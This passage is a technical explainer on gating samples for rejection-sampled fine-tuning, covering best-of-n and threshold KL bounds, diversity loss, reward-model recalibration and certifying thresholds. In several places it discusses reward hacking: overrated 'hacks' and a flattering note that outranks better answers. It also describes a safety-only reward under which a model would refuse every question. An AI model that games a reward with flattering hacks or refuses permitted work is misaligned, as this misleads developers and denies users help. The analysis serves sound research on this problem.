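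A developer who uses the score as a veto can rank the remaining answers by something else. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that answers questions by searching the web. An answer in the required format earned a reward of 1 if another language model judged it correct and 0.5 if not, and an answer in the wrong format earned 0. Answers needed a reward of at least 0.7, so only those judged correct and in the required format were accepted. *EvolveSearch* kept the accepted answer with the most search calls for each question, then selected the 2,000 with the most calls from the current and earlier rounds.

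The reward in this design can't push the model towards answers that merely look better than other correct ones. The ranking still pushes it towards longer searches, and the model made more search calls from round to round. The veto was more reliable than an ordinary reward model could provide, because the judge compared each answer with a known correct one.

Developers can combine the two uses of the score by keeping the best answer to each prompt only if it also clears a threshold. On the example scores, a threshold of 2 would keep the best note and no tax answer. This avoids training on the best of a bad set, but prompts whose answers all fall short drop out of the training data.

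### How far each gate moves the model

Suppose training works perfectly, so the new model produces each answer exactly as often as it would appear in an unlimited supply of accepted samples. Then the gate alone determines the new model's KL divergence from the old model.

Let π(y) be the old model's probability of writing answer y to a given prompt, and a(y) the probability that the gate accepts it. The acceptance rate p is the sum of π(y) · a(y) over all answers, and the accepted answers follow the filtered distribution

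q(y) = π(y) · a(y) / p.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over the accepted answers. Since q(y)/π(y) equals a(y)/p, this gives

KL = −ln p + average of ln a(y) over the accepted answers.

A threshold accepts every passing answer with certainty, so the last term is zero and the divergence is −ln p. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the divergence is 2.30 nats, and each halving of the rate adds 0.69 nats.

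With random acceptance the last term is negative, so the model moves less than it would with a threshold at the same acceptance rate. If the model can produce only the six thank-you notes, each equally likely, the gate with β = 1 accepts 42% of the draws and moves the model by 0.30 nats. A threshold that accepted 42% would move it by 0.86 nats. The random gate sometimes accepts weaker notes, which keeps the new model closer to the old one.

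Best-of-n needs a separate derivation, because whether an answer passes depends on the other draws. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer, so that u = 0.9 marks the 90th percentile. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the winners. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, so

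KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 10 this is 1.40 nats. A threshold that also needs ten draws per accepted answer moves the model considerably further.

| Draws per accepted answer | Fixed threshold | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 10 | 2.30 nats | 1.40 nats |
| 100 | 4.61 nats | 3.62 nats |

The difference arises because best-of-n selects from a small group of answers. In 35% of groups of ten, no answer is in the model's top tenth, and the gate accepts the best one anyway. In other groups, several answers are in the top tenth, and the gate keeps only one. If the developer instead drew thousands of answers to a prompt and kept the best tenth, this variation would average out and the divergence would approach 2.30 nats.

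Best-of-10 causes about as much divergence in the model as a threshold that accepts the top quarter of answers. The accepted answers average the 91st percentile by score with best-of-10 and the 88th with the threshold, so best-of-n gets slightly higher scores for the same divergence. This is an advantage only if a higher score still means a better answer.

### When the best-of-n formula overstates the change

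Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, selection can at most make the good answer certain, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

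The formula fails here because the model often gives the same answer. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in 100,000, the error at n = 10 is below 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore almost exact for essays and long explanations, but it can be far too high for one-word answers or for a model that has begun to repeat itself.

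*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to the more realistic case in which different answers can have the same score. It also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over answers from the old model and measures how much rarer they have become. For best-of-n, this bound is n − 1 − ln n, or 6.70 nats at n = 10. For a threshold, the divergence is infinite because rejected answers have zero probability after filtering. Under best-of-n, mediocre answers become rare but remain possible, since all n draws may be mediocre.

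### Training as fitting the filtered distribution

Fine-tuning on accepted samples minimises the average of −ln π_new(y), where π_new(y) is the new model's probability of an accepted answer y. This loss equals the entropy of the filtered distribution plus the KL divergence of that distribution from the new model. Training can't change the entropy, so it can reduce the loss only by bringing the new model closer to the filtered distribution.

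Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use this view in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* to explain what a pass-or-fail filter does. The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the old model of any distribution that produces only passing answers. The filter removes the failures and keeps the relative probabilities of the passing answers. Suppose a model finds three correct proofs of a theorem with probabilities of 4%, 2% and 1%, and fails otherwise. After filtering, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%, so the most common proof is still twice as likely as the next one.

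A filter can make existing answers more frequent, but it can't add an answer that the old model would never write. It also doesn't change how common the passing answers are relative to each other. If 10% of them are hacks, a new model trained perfectly on them will produce hacks 10% of the time.

*GRAFT*, the framework in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, extends the analysis to gates that accept answers with some probability or compare them with other draws. It connects these gates to a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus α times the KL divergence from the old model. The solution to that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π(y) · exp(r(y)/α). Accepted samples follow π(y) · a(y), up to a constant, where a(y) is now the average chance of acceptance over the other draws. The two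 expressions match if

reshaped reward / α = ln a(y).

Every gate that favours higher scores thus solves the reinforcement learning problem for some reshaped version of the reward. For random acceptance, taking α equal to β, the reshaped reward is the original score minus a constant. For a threshold it is zero above the cut-off and minus infinity below it, which is a pure veto. For best-of-n, the quantity on the left is (n − 1) ln F, where F is the share of the model's answers that score lower. (One line of the paper has n in place of n − 1, but its general formula gives n − 1.)

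Under best-of-n selection, an answer's chance of being accepted depends on its percentile, regardless of whether the top answer leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. At n = 10, an answer at the 99th percentile has a 91% chance of beating nine other draws, an answer at the 90th has a 39% chance, and a median answer has a 0.2% chance.

The result means a gate limits how far the model moves even without a KL penalty in the training loss. But this limit protects only weakly against hacks. The reshaped reward rises with the proxy reward, so any answer the reward model overrates stays overrated. The theorem also applies to every increasing gate, good or bad, so it gives no reason to trust a particular one.

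A short training run may end well before the model reaches the filtered distribution. A long run on few samples can move the model much further than −ln p because, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out, rejection-sampled fine-tuning uses a finite pool and can overfit to it. For example, if the old model gave each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 60%, a model that memorised the answer word for word would have moved by about 100 nats on that prompt. The formulas describe the filtered distribution, so a developer who wants to know how far the trained model moved has to measure it.

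### Lost prompts and over-represented prompts

If each answer to a prompt has probability p of passing the gate, the chance that none of K answers passes is (1 − p)^K. A hard prompt with p = 5% drops out of the data 74% of the time with six draws and 4% with 64. Drawing more answers keeps more of these prompts, but most of the extra computing produces answers that the gate rejects.

The prompts that remain contribute unequally. With the same number of draws, an easy prompt with p = 60% supplies twelve times as many accepted answers as one with p = 5%. This changes the mix of prompts, which can account for much of a gate's effect. Suppose again that the six answers to each prompt in the example are all the model can give. The fixed threshold accepts five of the twelve, which is a divergence of 0.88 nats over prompts and answers together. About 0.19 nats of this comes from the change in the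 mix, since the notes now make up 80% of the data. Accepting the top third of the pool gives a divergence of 1.10 nats, and 0.69 of that comes from the change in the mix, because this gate removes the tax question.

The amount the model has to change also varies by prompt. A threshold of 1.5 requires it to move by 0.41 nats on the thank-you note and by 1.79 on the tax question. The model has to change most on the prompt with only one accepted example, and if that example is a hack, nothing in the training set offsets it.

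Capping the number of accepted answers per prompt reduces the imbalance, as the cap of five did in *Aletheia*. Best-of-n removes it because it accepts exactly one answer per prompt.

### Loss of diversity

A finite sample can't preserve the relative frequency of rare passing answers, although in theory a filter does. If a correct but unusual method appears in 1% of the model's answers, 64 draws will miss it 53% of the time. When that happens, the training set contains only the common methods, so the new model is even less likely to use the unusual one and the next round will probably miss it as well.

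Strict ranking narrows the answers further. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of a reward for safety alone. A refusal maximises this reward, so a model that always produced the highest-scoring answer would refuse every question.

One way to measure diversity is to compare pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If pass@1 rises and pass@k falls, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve but has lost some of its rarer solutions. In *B-STaR*, a study from late 2024, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, compared with ordinary supervised training, raised pass@1 on the MATH benchmark from 17.0% to 23.0% but lowered pass@32 from 60.8% to 57.2%.

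Part of the loss comes from the training objective rather than the filter. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on formal proofs in Lean, a language where a program can check every proof. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used 200 test problems. All the methods used the same checker but differed in how they penalised departures from the filtered distribution. The method in the "fitted" row used the same objective as rejection-sampled fine-tuning, but drew fresh samples from the updated model instead of using a fixed pool.

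| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Fitted to the filtered distribution | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| GRPO, the reinforcement learning method | 70.0% | 81.0% |

The supervised objective heavily penalizes a model for assigning a very low probability to any accepted proof, so it tends to preserve rare proofs, but the model also keeps some probability on failures. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt success by more than twice as much as supervised training did, but it had a net loss of 11 of the 200 problems that the starting model could solve within 256 attempts. The supervised model's gain of three problems could easily be chance.

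The fresh samples may explain why diversity persisted here but fell in *B-STaR*, though the tasks and models also differed. *GRAFT* includes another remedy, a gate that accepts only one copy of each distinct passing answer. The paper used it for generating molecules, where a program can check whether two structures are identical. For essays, a developer would first have to decide when two answers count as the same.

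### Experiments with threshold and temperature

Many developers use the same acceptance rule throughout training. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) adjusted the rule during training, along with the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. They trained Mistral-7B on 11,500 mathematics problems with known answers, in nine rounds of 500 training steps, and sampled 64 solutions per problem.

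A solution earned 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward model, which scores each step, added between −1 and 1, determined by the weakest step. The gate accepted every solution whose total was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0, it accepts almost every correct solution, and also any wrong solution whose steps all score above 0.

To choose the settings, the researchers defined a balance score for each problem:

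balance score = min(c/6, 1) · c/m,

where m is the number of accepted solutions and c is the number of distinct correct ones among them. The 6 is roughly the number of solutions per problem that the training run needed. If the gate accepts two solutions and both are correct, the balance score is 0.33, because there are too few. If it accepts 64, of which 16 are correct, the balance score is 0.25, because most are wrong. The limit of 1 on the first factor stops easy problems from raising the average by supplying dozens of correct solutions.

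Before each round, the researchers tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 and thresholds from −1 to 1 on 600 problems, and used the pair with the highest average balance score. The temperature started at 0.5 and settled at about 1.1. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in all later ones. ReST, an earlier method, instead raises the threshold from round to round.

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
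|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 and threshold 0 throughout | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Temperature 1.1 and threshold −0.1 throughout | 40.4% | 18.2% |
| Only the threshold adjusted | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Both adjusted | 53.8% | 27.8% |

GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level word problems, and MATH is harder. Adjusting the temperature accounted for most of the gain on GSM8K. The threshold's contribution is less certain, because adjusting it alone gained seven of the 500 problems on the MATH test, which is within the range of chance. The second row is more informative, because the settings that scored best in the last round did harm when the researchers used them from the start. A gate that suits a trained model may therefore not suit the same model before training.

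Pass@32 on MATH was 67.2% with both adjustments, against 62.6% with fixed settings and the same kind of reward, so the adjustments also helped to preserve diversity. The gains were smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, for which adjusting both settings raised accuracy from 59.7% to 61.6% on GSM8K and from 27.8% to 29.2% on MATH. A developer can't compute the balance score without knowing which solutions are correct, and for essays or advice that would require human labels in every round.

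*EvolveSearch* tested how much the number of accepted samples matters. Zhang and colleagues dropped the ranking by search calls and fine-tuned on 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 samples, then applied the same reinforcement learning each time. Accuracy on the four question sets that resembled the training data stayed between 75.2% and 75.6%, with no trend. The paper concludes that quality matters more than quantity, but the four runs varied only the quantity. The results suggest that a stricter gate need not lower accuracy just because it leaves less data, although the reinforcement learning may have evened out the differences.

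## Recalibrating the scores and setting the threshold

Suppose a developer wants no more than one accepted answer in five to be bad. Raw reward scores don't show where to set the threshold, because a score of 2 has no fixed meaning. The developer needs labelled examples, and can use them either to convert every score into a probability or to choose a threshold directly.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T, so that the predicted preference becomes

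P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid((r(y) − r(y′)) / T).

A temperature T above 1 pulls all predictions towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0% and 100%. (The sampling temperature is a separate setting.) To fit T, the developer needs pairs of answers that people have compared and that were not used to train the reward model. The developer then chooses the T that minimises the average loss −log sigmoid((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T) on those pairs, leaving the reward model unchanged. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred pairs can be enough.

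Temperature scaling corrects some, but not all, of the miscalibration in the overconfident reward model from the earlier reliability table. If every prediction in a bin equals the bin's average, the best-fitting temperature is T = 1.67.

| Original prediction | Prediction after scaling | People preferred the predicted winner |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 54% |
| 68% | 61% | 64% |
| 82% | 71% | 74% |
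| 95% | 85% | 80% |

The ECE falls by half, from 0.047 to 0.024, but the most confident predictions are still 5 points too high and the others are now slightly too low. This reward model's overconfidence grows too quickly at high confidence for a single T to correct it across the whole range.

The method can also fail completely when errors go in opposite directions. If a reward model is overconfident on medical questions and underconfident on poems, the best T for the mixture may be close to 1, which leaves both errors in place.

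Majority votes cause another problem. Suppose 65% of people prefer the first answer in each of 100 pairs. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair, about 65 labels favour the first answer, and the fitted T will reflect this. If a large panel votes on each pair and the dataset records only the majority, nearly all 100 labels favour the first answer, and the fitted T will make the predictions far too confident.

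*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect on image classifiers and on small language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each image had about 50 human labels and each sentence pair had 100. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, fitting T to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the full set of labels than fitting T to the full set. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The T fitted to the full set was 1.26 to 3.48 times the T fitted to single labels. Some of the gap in language may have another cause, because the sentence pairs came from a dataset built around ambiguous cases. People also often disagree about the essays and advice that reward models judge, so developers should probably keep the individual votes.

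### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and can turn the score of a single answer into the probability that the answer is acceptable:

P(acceptable) = sigmoid(a · s + b).

This method requires individual answers that people have marked as acceptable or not. The developer picks the a and b that make those labels most probable. For example, if a = 0.8 and b = −1, an answer with a score of 2 has a 65% chance of being acceptable, and one with a score of 3 has an 80% chance. If the developer instead fits a and b to pairs of answers, with each pair entered in both orders, b comes out as zero and the method is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

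The weakness of Platt scaling is that it always fits an S-shaped curve. Most labelled answers have middling scores, so they largely determine the curve, including at scores with few or no labels. With the same a and b, an answer that scores 6 gets a 98% chance of being acceptable, even if no labelled answer scored above 4.

Isotonic regression does not assume a fixed shape and requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower share of acceptable answers, which produces a step function. In this invented example, each band has the same number of labelled answers, and hacks are common above a score of 4.

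| Score | Acceptable answers | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 to 4 | 90% | 75% |
| Above 4 | 60% | 75% |

The top two bands break the rule, so the method merges them and assigns both their average of 75%. This figure is correct for the two bands together. But the best answers score between 3 and 4, and a gate that accepts everything above a cut-off can't accept them without also accepting the hacks.

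Isotonic regression needs more labels than the other two methods because it estimates each step only from the answers within it. If the top step contains ten answers, nine of them acceptable, its estimate has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points. In Dogah's experiments, isotonic regression fitted to single labels also fell short in all nine combinations.

### Why most gates ignore these corrections

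Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a > 0, and isotonic regression each apply a single non-decreasing function to every score, so they can't reverse the order of two answers, although isotonic regression can give both the same score.

Recalibration doesn't change the order of the twelve answers from the comparison of gates. The Platt map with a = 0.8 and b = −1 converts the scores of the four best thank-you notes from 3.0, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7 to 80%, 75%, 66% and 59%, and the score of the best tax answer from 1.6 to 57%. Best-of-6 therefore keeps the same note and the same tax answer as before, and a gate that accepts the top third of the pool still takes the same four notes. The flattering note that the reward model wrongly scored 3.5 now has a probability of 86% and still comes first.

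The map helps only a developer who uses an absolute threshold. The old cut-off of 1.5 corresponds to a 55% chance that an answer is acceptable. If that is too low, the developer can require 70%, which corresponds to a raw score of 2.3 and accepts only two notes. Recalibration therefore lets the developer set the threshold as a probability, but some cut-off on the raw scores would always accept the same answers.

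Isotonic regression creates ties because it gives answers on the same step equal probabilities. A developer who needs a single best answer can break the tie with the raw score, which restores the original order. Temperature scaling affects random acceptance because the acceptance probability depends on the size of the score gaps. Dividing all scores by T has the same effect as multiplying the gate's β by T.

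A correction can change which answers best-of-n selects only if it uses information other than the score, such as the content of the answer, but it can change which answers enter the top fraction of a pool just by treating prompts differently.

### Quantiles under the model's own samples

One correction that depends on the prompt replaces each score with its rank among the model's own answers to that prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the calibrated reward of an answer y to a prompt x as

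C(x, y) = share of the model's answers to x that score below y + half the share that score the same.

In practice, one draws K answers to each prompt from the model as it was before training and compares each new answer's score with theirs. The study used K = 100. If a new answer outscores 90 of the 100 and ties with none, its calibrated reward is 0.90.

Calibration preserves the order of answers within a prompt, so best-of-n picks the same answer as before, but it changes the results of gates that compare answers across prompts. If each prompt's six answers serve as their own reference set, the thank-you notes and the tax answers get the same calibrated rewards of 0.92, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.25 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.7 then accepts the top two answers to each prompt, whereas a threshold of 1.5 on the raw scores accepted four notes and one tax answer. In general, a threshold of t accepts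 a fraction 1 − t of the model's answers to every prompt.

This solves the problem of the unknown constants. Adding 2 points to every tax score leaves the ranks unchanged, as does applying any other increasing map, even a different one for each prompt.

Recalibration takes K extra samples per prompt, and the resulting ranks are still rough. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within √(ln(2/δ) / (2K)) of the true ones. With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.14, so an answer measured at the 90th percentile might have a true rank at the 76th. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 2,000 samples per prompt.

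The paper also measures, on a small scale, how far ordinary reward scores are from these ranks. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampled 100 answers to each of ten random test prompts, and plotted the scores against the ranks. For most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt. The paper shows this only as a plot and gives no summary number.

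Balashankar and colleagues conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated, but miscalibration in this sense is different from disagreement with people. C is calculated without any human judgements. The best tax answer and the best note both get 0.92, although the Platt map gave them a 57% and an 80% chance of being acceptable. The rank also counts every win in full, even if the reward model gives only a 51% probability that people would prefer the winner. A reward model could match human choices perfectly and still be far from the diagonal on this plot, for instance if nearly all 100 answers are equally good and have almost the same score.

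The calibrated reward improved reinforcement learning in the study. At the same KL divergence, the trained model had higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than models from several established methods, and it roughly matched them on summaries. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. One plausible reason for the improvement is that C cannot exceed 1, so an answer with an extreme score gets hardly more reward than any other top answer. This limit would not help in rejection-sampled fine-tuning if the gate takes a fixed share of answers per prompt, because that selection depends only on their ranking.

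### Recalibrating process reward models

Developers often interpret a process reward model's score for a step as the probability that a model continuing from that step will reach the right answer. This makes calibration easier to check than it is for essay scores, because developers can have the model finish the solution many times and count how often it is correct.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested a leading open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It usually overestimated the chance of success, especially for weak models and hard problems. This is partly because the true chance depends on which model continues the solution, and the reward model isn't given that information.

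To correct this, the researchers sampled solutions to 500 training problems, cut them off at each step and measured how often the model succeeded from there. They then replaced the last layer of the reward model and trained it to predict several quantiles of the success rate, including the 10% quantile, a low estimate that the true rate should fall below only 10% of the time. If the true rate is p and the prediction is r, the loss for the 10% quantile is

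0.1 · max(0, p − r) + 0.9 · max(0, r − p).

Predicting 0.5 when the true rate is 0.4 gives a loss of 0.09, while predicting 0.3 gives a loss of only 0.01. Training therefore pushes the prediction down until overestimates are rare. For the calibration figures, the researchers used the median prediction. MATH500 resembles the problems used for fitting, while the AIME competition problems are harder and less like them.

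| Model that wrote the solutions | Test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so a constant prediction near zero would do about as well as the near-perfect 0.004. A version of ECE that weights every bin equally also got slightly worse for both 7-billion-parameter models on MATH500. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression helped when almost all predictions were too high, but generally failed on AIME because they apply the same shift to every problem.

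Unlike those two methods, the retrained layer uses the content of the solution, so it can change the order of answers, but Park and colleagues kept the original scores for ranking and used the new ones only to decide how many solutions to draw. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), which is 90 draws for p = 5% and 7 for p = 50%. If the reward model's estimate is 50% when the true chance is 5%, sampling would stop after 7 draws, and 70% of the time none of them would be right.

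In the experiment, the procedure drew about one solution per MATH500 problem with the original scores, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems. Always drawing 64 solutions per problem raised this to 47.6%. With the recalibrated scores, the model solved 46.2% with 64% as many draws. A developer could set the number of samples per prompt in the same way, so that hard prompts don't drop out of the training data.

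A correction from 2026 does change the selection. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, trained several scoring heads on one network. A small second network gives more weight to the heads that are likely to be reliable for a given solution. A fixed formula then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is the head's prediction. This shifts weight towards the lower predictions, so disagreement between the heads lowers a solution's score. Suppose two heads with equal weight predict 0.9 and 0.5 for one solution, and both predict 0.65 for another. The plain averages are 0.70 and 0.65, so the first solution ranks higher. With β₂ = 0.2, the first solution's score falls to 0.55 and the second ranks higher.

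The researchers tested this on four benchmarks of questions about images. The same 8-billion-parameter model generated the answers and served as the base for the reward models. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks and includes two alternative training methods for comparison.

| Process reward model | ECE | Accuracy with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.257 | 55.0% |
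| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| DreamPRM | 0.286 | 55.6% |
| Method of Qiao and colleagues | 0.186 | 56.5% |

A single answer was right 51.8% of the time. Leaving out the shift towards lower predictions lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each benchmark. These differences are small, since results on a single benchmark often varied by about a point between training runs. The new method improved both calibration and selection, but the two did not go together across the whole table, since BetaPRM and DreamPRM had a worse ECE than standard training but selected slightly better answers.

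Calibration can also be part of a language model's own training. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) attached a small network to the model to estimate, partway through a solution, whether the final answer will be right. Rewarding the model for accurate estimates made it less accurate at the task, and rewarding it for a wide gap in confidence between promising and unpromising points worked better. Across the mathematics benchmarks, the average ECE was 0.101 before reinforcement learning, 0.130 after ordinary GRPO and 0.091 with the new reward, so much of the improvement over GRPO came from avoiding the calibration loss that GRPO caused. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with GRPO and 61.8% with the new reward.

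### From a tolerated error rate to a threshold

A developer who only needs a cut-off can test thresholds directly, without converting scores to probabilities. One way to do this is Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate α, such as 20% bad answers among those accepted, and a risk δ, such as 10%. The method guarantees that the probability of certifying a threshold with an error rate above α is at most δ.

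Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a version that fits a gate well:

1. Draw a calibration set of answers and have people label each one as acceptable or not.
2. Fix a grid of thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the n answers that pass it and the share of them that are bad.
4. Add a margin for chance to get an upper bound on the true error rate.
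5. If the bound is at most α, certify the threshold and move to the next lower one. At the first failure, stop.
6. Use the lowest certified threshold.

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

upper bound = observed error + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For δ = 0.1, the margin is 12 percentage points with 100 accepted answers and 4 points with 1,000.

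In the following invented example, people have labelled 3,000 answers and the developer tolerates an error rate of 20%.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Bad answers | Observed error | Margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 10.0 | 16.0% | Certified |
| 3.5 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 7.1 | 15.1% | Certified |
| 3.0 | 500 | 50 | 10.0% | 5.5 | 15.5% | Certified |
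| 2.5 | 800 | 112 | 14.0% | 4.3 | 18.3% | Certified |
| 2.0 | 1,200 | 216 | 18.0% | 3.5 | 21.5% | Failed |

The developer sets the cut-off at 2.5. At 2.0 the observed error is also below 20%, but with 1,200 answers this could be luck.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps the chance of a false certificate from growing with the number of thresholds tested. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true error exceeds 20% only if the strictest such threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. A developer who instead tested 200 thresholds in any order, and divided δ by 200 to compensate, would get an upper bound of 21.2% on the error at a threshold of 2.5 and would have to use 3.0.

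Stopping at the first failure can end the procedure too early, because very strict thresholds accept few answers and so have wide margins. If the grid began at 4.5, where 40 answers pass and one is bad, the upper bound would be 21.9%, and the procedure would stop there and certify nothing. Even with no bad answers, Hoeffding's margin requires 38 accepted answers for a 20% limit and 150 for a 10% limit. The developer should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, and can check this from the scores alone before looking at the labels.

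### What conformal risk control counts as an error

Kotte calls the procedure above conformal risk control, but the name usually refers to a simpler rule with a different guarantee. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, use that rule to decide whether to release a language model's answer or hold it back. The loss is 1 if the gate accepts an answer and the answer is bad, and 0 in every other case. With one label per answer, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

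(number of accepted bad answers + 1) / (number of labelled answers + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is bad but accepted. The expected loss on a new answer is then at most α. Pang and colleagues proved the same guarantee for versions that make the threshold more stable by averaging over batches of labelled answers.

This loss is the share of all answers, including rejected ones, that are both bad and accepted. In the example, the rule with α = 5% also selects a threshold of 2.5, since 113 / 3,001 is 3.8% and the next threshold gives 7.2%, but 14% of the accepted answers are bad. If a gate accepts only one answer in ten, a 5% limit on this loss allows up to half the training data to be bad. A guard is meant to limit the share of bad answers among the accepted ones, so a developer who uses this rule has to divide α by the acceptance rate to find the share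 it allows.

The rule counts errors this way because it requires a loss that can't rise as the threshold gets stricter. Rejecting more answers never adds an accepted bad one, but it can raise the error rate among accepted answers if hacks are most common among the highest-scoring answers. Learn-then-Test works even when the loss can rise, because it tests each threshold separately.

Conformal risk control limits the loss on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose loss exceeds the limit. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee because it limits how often this happens.

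### When certification is impossible

If more of the model's answers are bad than the developer tolerates, the gate has to reject some, and Kotte calculates the minimum. Let μ be the share of bad answers before filtering and p the share the gate accepts. At most αp of all answers are both accepted and bad, and at most 1 − p are rejected and bad, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

share rejected ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

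If 40% of the answers are bad and at most 20% of the accepted answers may be bad, every valid gate must reject at least 25% of all the answers. More labels or a better formula can't lower this minimum.

In rejection-sampled fine-tuning this minimum is rarely a problem, because the gate usually rejects most answers. How well the score separates good answers from bad ones matters more. In this example, the gate can reach the 25% minimum only if the lowest-scoring quarter of answers are all bad. If the score contains no information about quality, accepted answers are as likely to be bad as rejected ones at any threshold, so the only safe option is to reject every answer.

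Kotte tested how often certification succeeds, using six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names or data fields, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. The scores were six measures of the model's confidence. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with error limits of up to 20% and δ = 0.1.

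| Bound | Combinations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) |

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance, which is small when nearly all accepted answers are good. For the threshold of 3.0 in the example above, it reduces the margin from 5.5 points to 4.7. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and uses each label to bet that the true error rate is below α. Good answers increase the stake and bad ones reduce it. If the true error rate is α or higher, the stake can't grow on average, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Reaching that level certifies the threshold. With only a tenth of the data for calibration, the betting method certified 4.2% of the combinations, while Hoeffding's bound certified 1.1%.

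Certificates were rare but reliable. The methods certified 51, 72 and 80 gates, and none of these exceeded its limit on the test data. Over five random splits, each method had one violation in several hundred. Most failures to certify occurred where the models made many errors. On one set of factual questions, 80% of the answers were wrong and no method certified anything, even with a 20% limit. With a 40% limit, only 13% of the combinations were certified for factual questions and 28% for extracting names.

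The scores in this study were confidence measures, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, and many were barely better than chance at separating good outputs from bad. A reward model might do better on the kind of task it was trained for. The study's tasks all had reference answers, which kept labeling costs low, but for essays or advice the developer would have to pay people to judge each calibration answer.

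### The calibration set must match the new samples

All these guarantees assume that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Both sets of answers must come from the same model with the same sampling settings, and the calibration prompts must be drawn in the same way as the training prompts. A guarantee for one round of fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically cover the next, because the model that generates the answers has changed.

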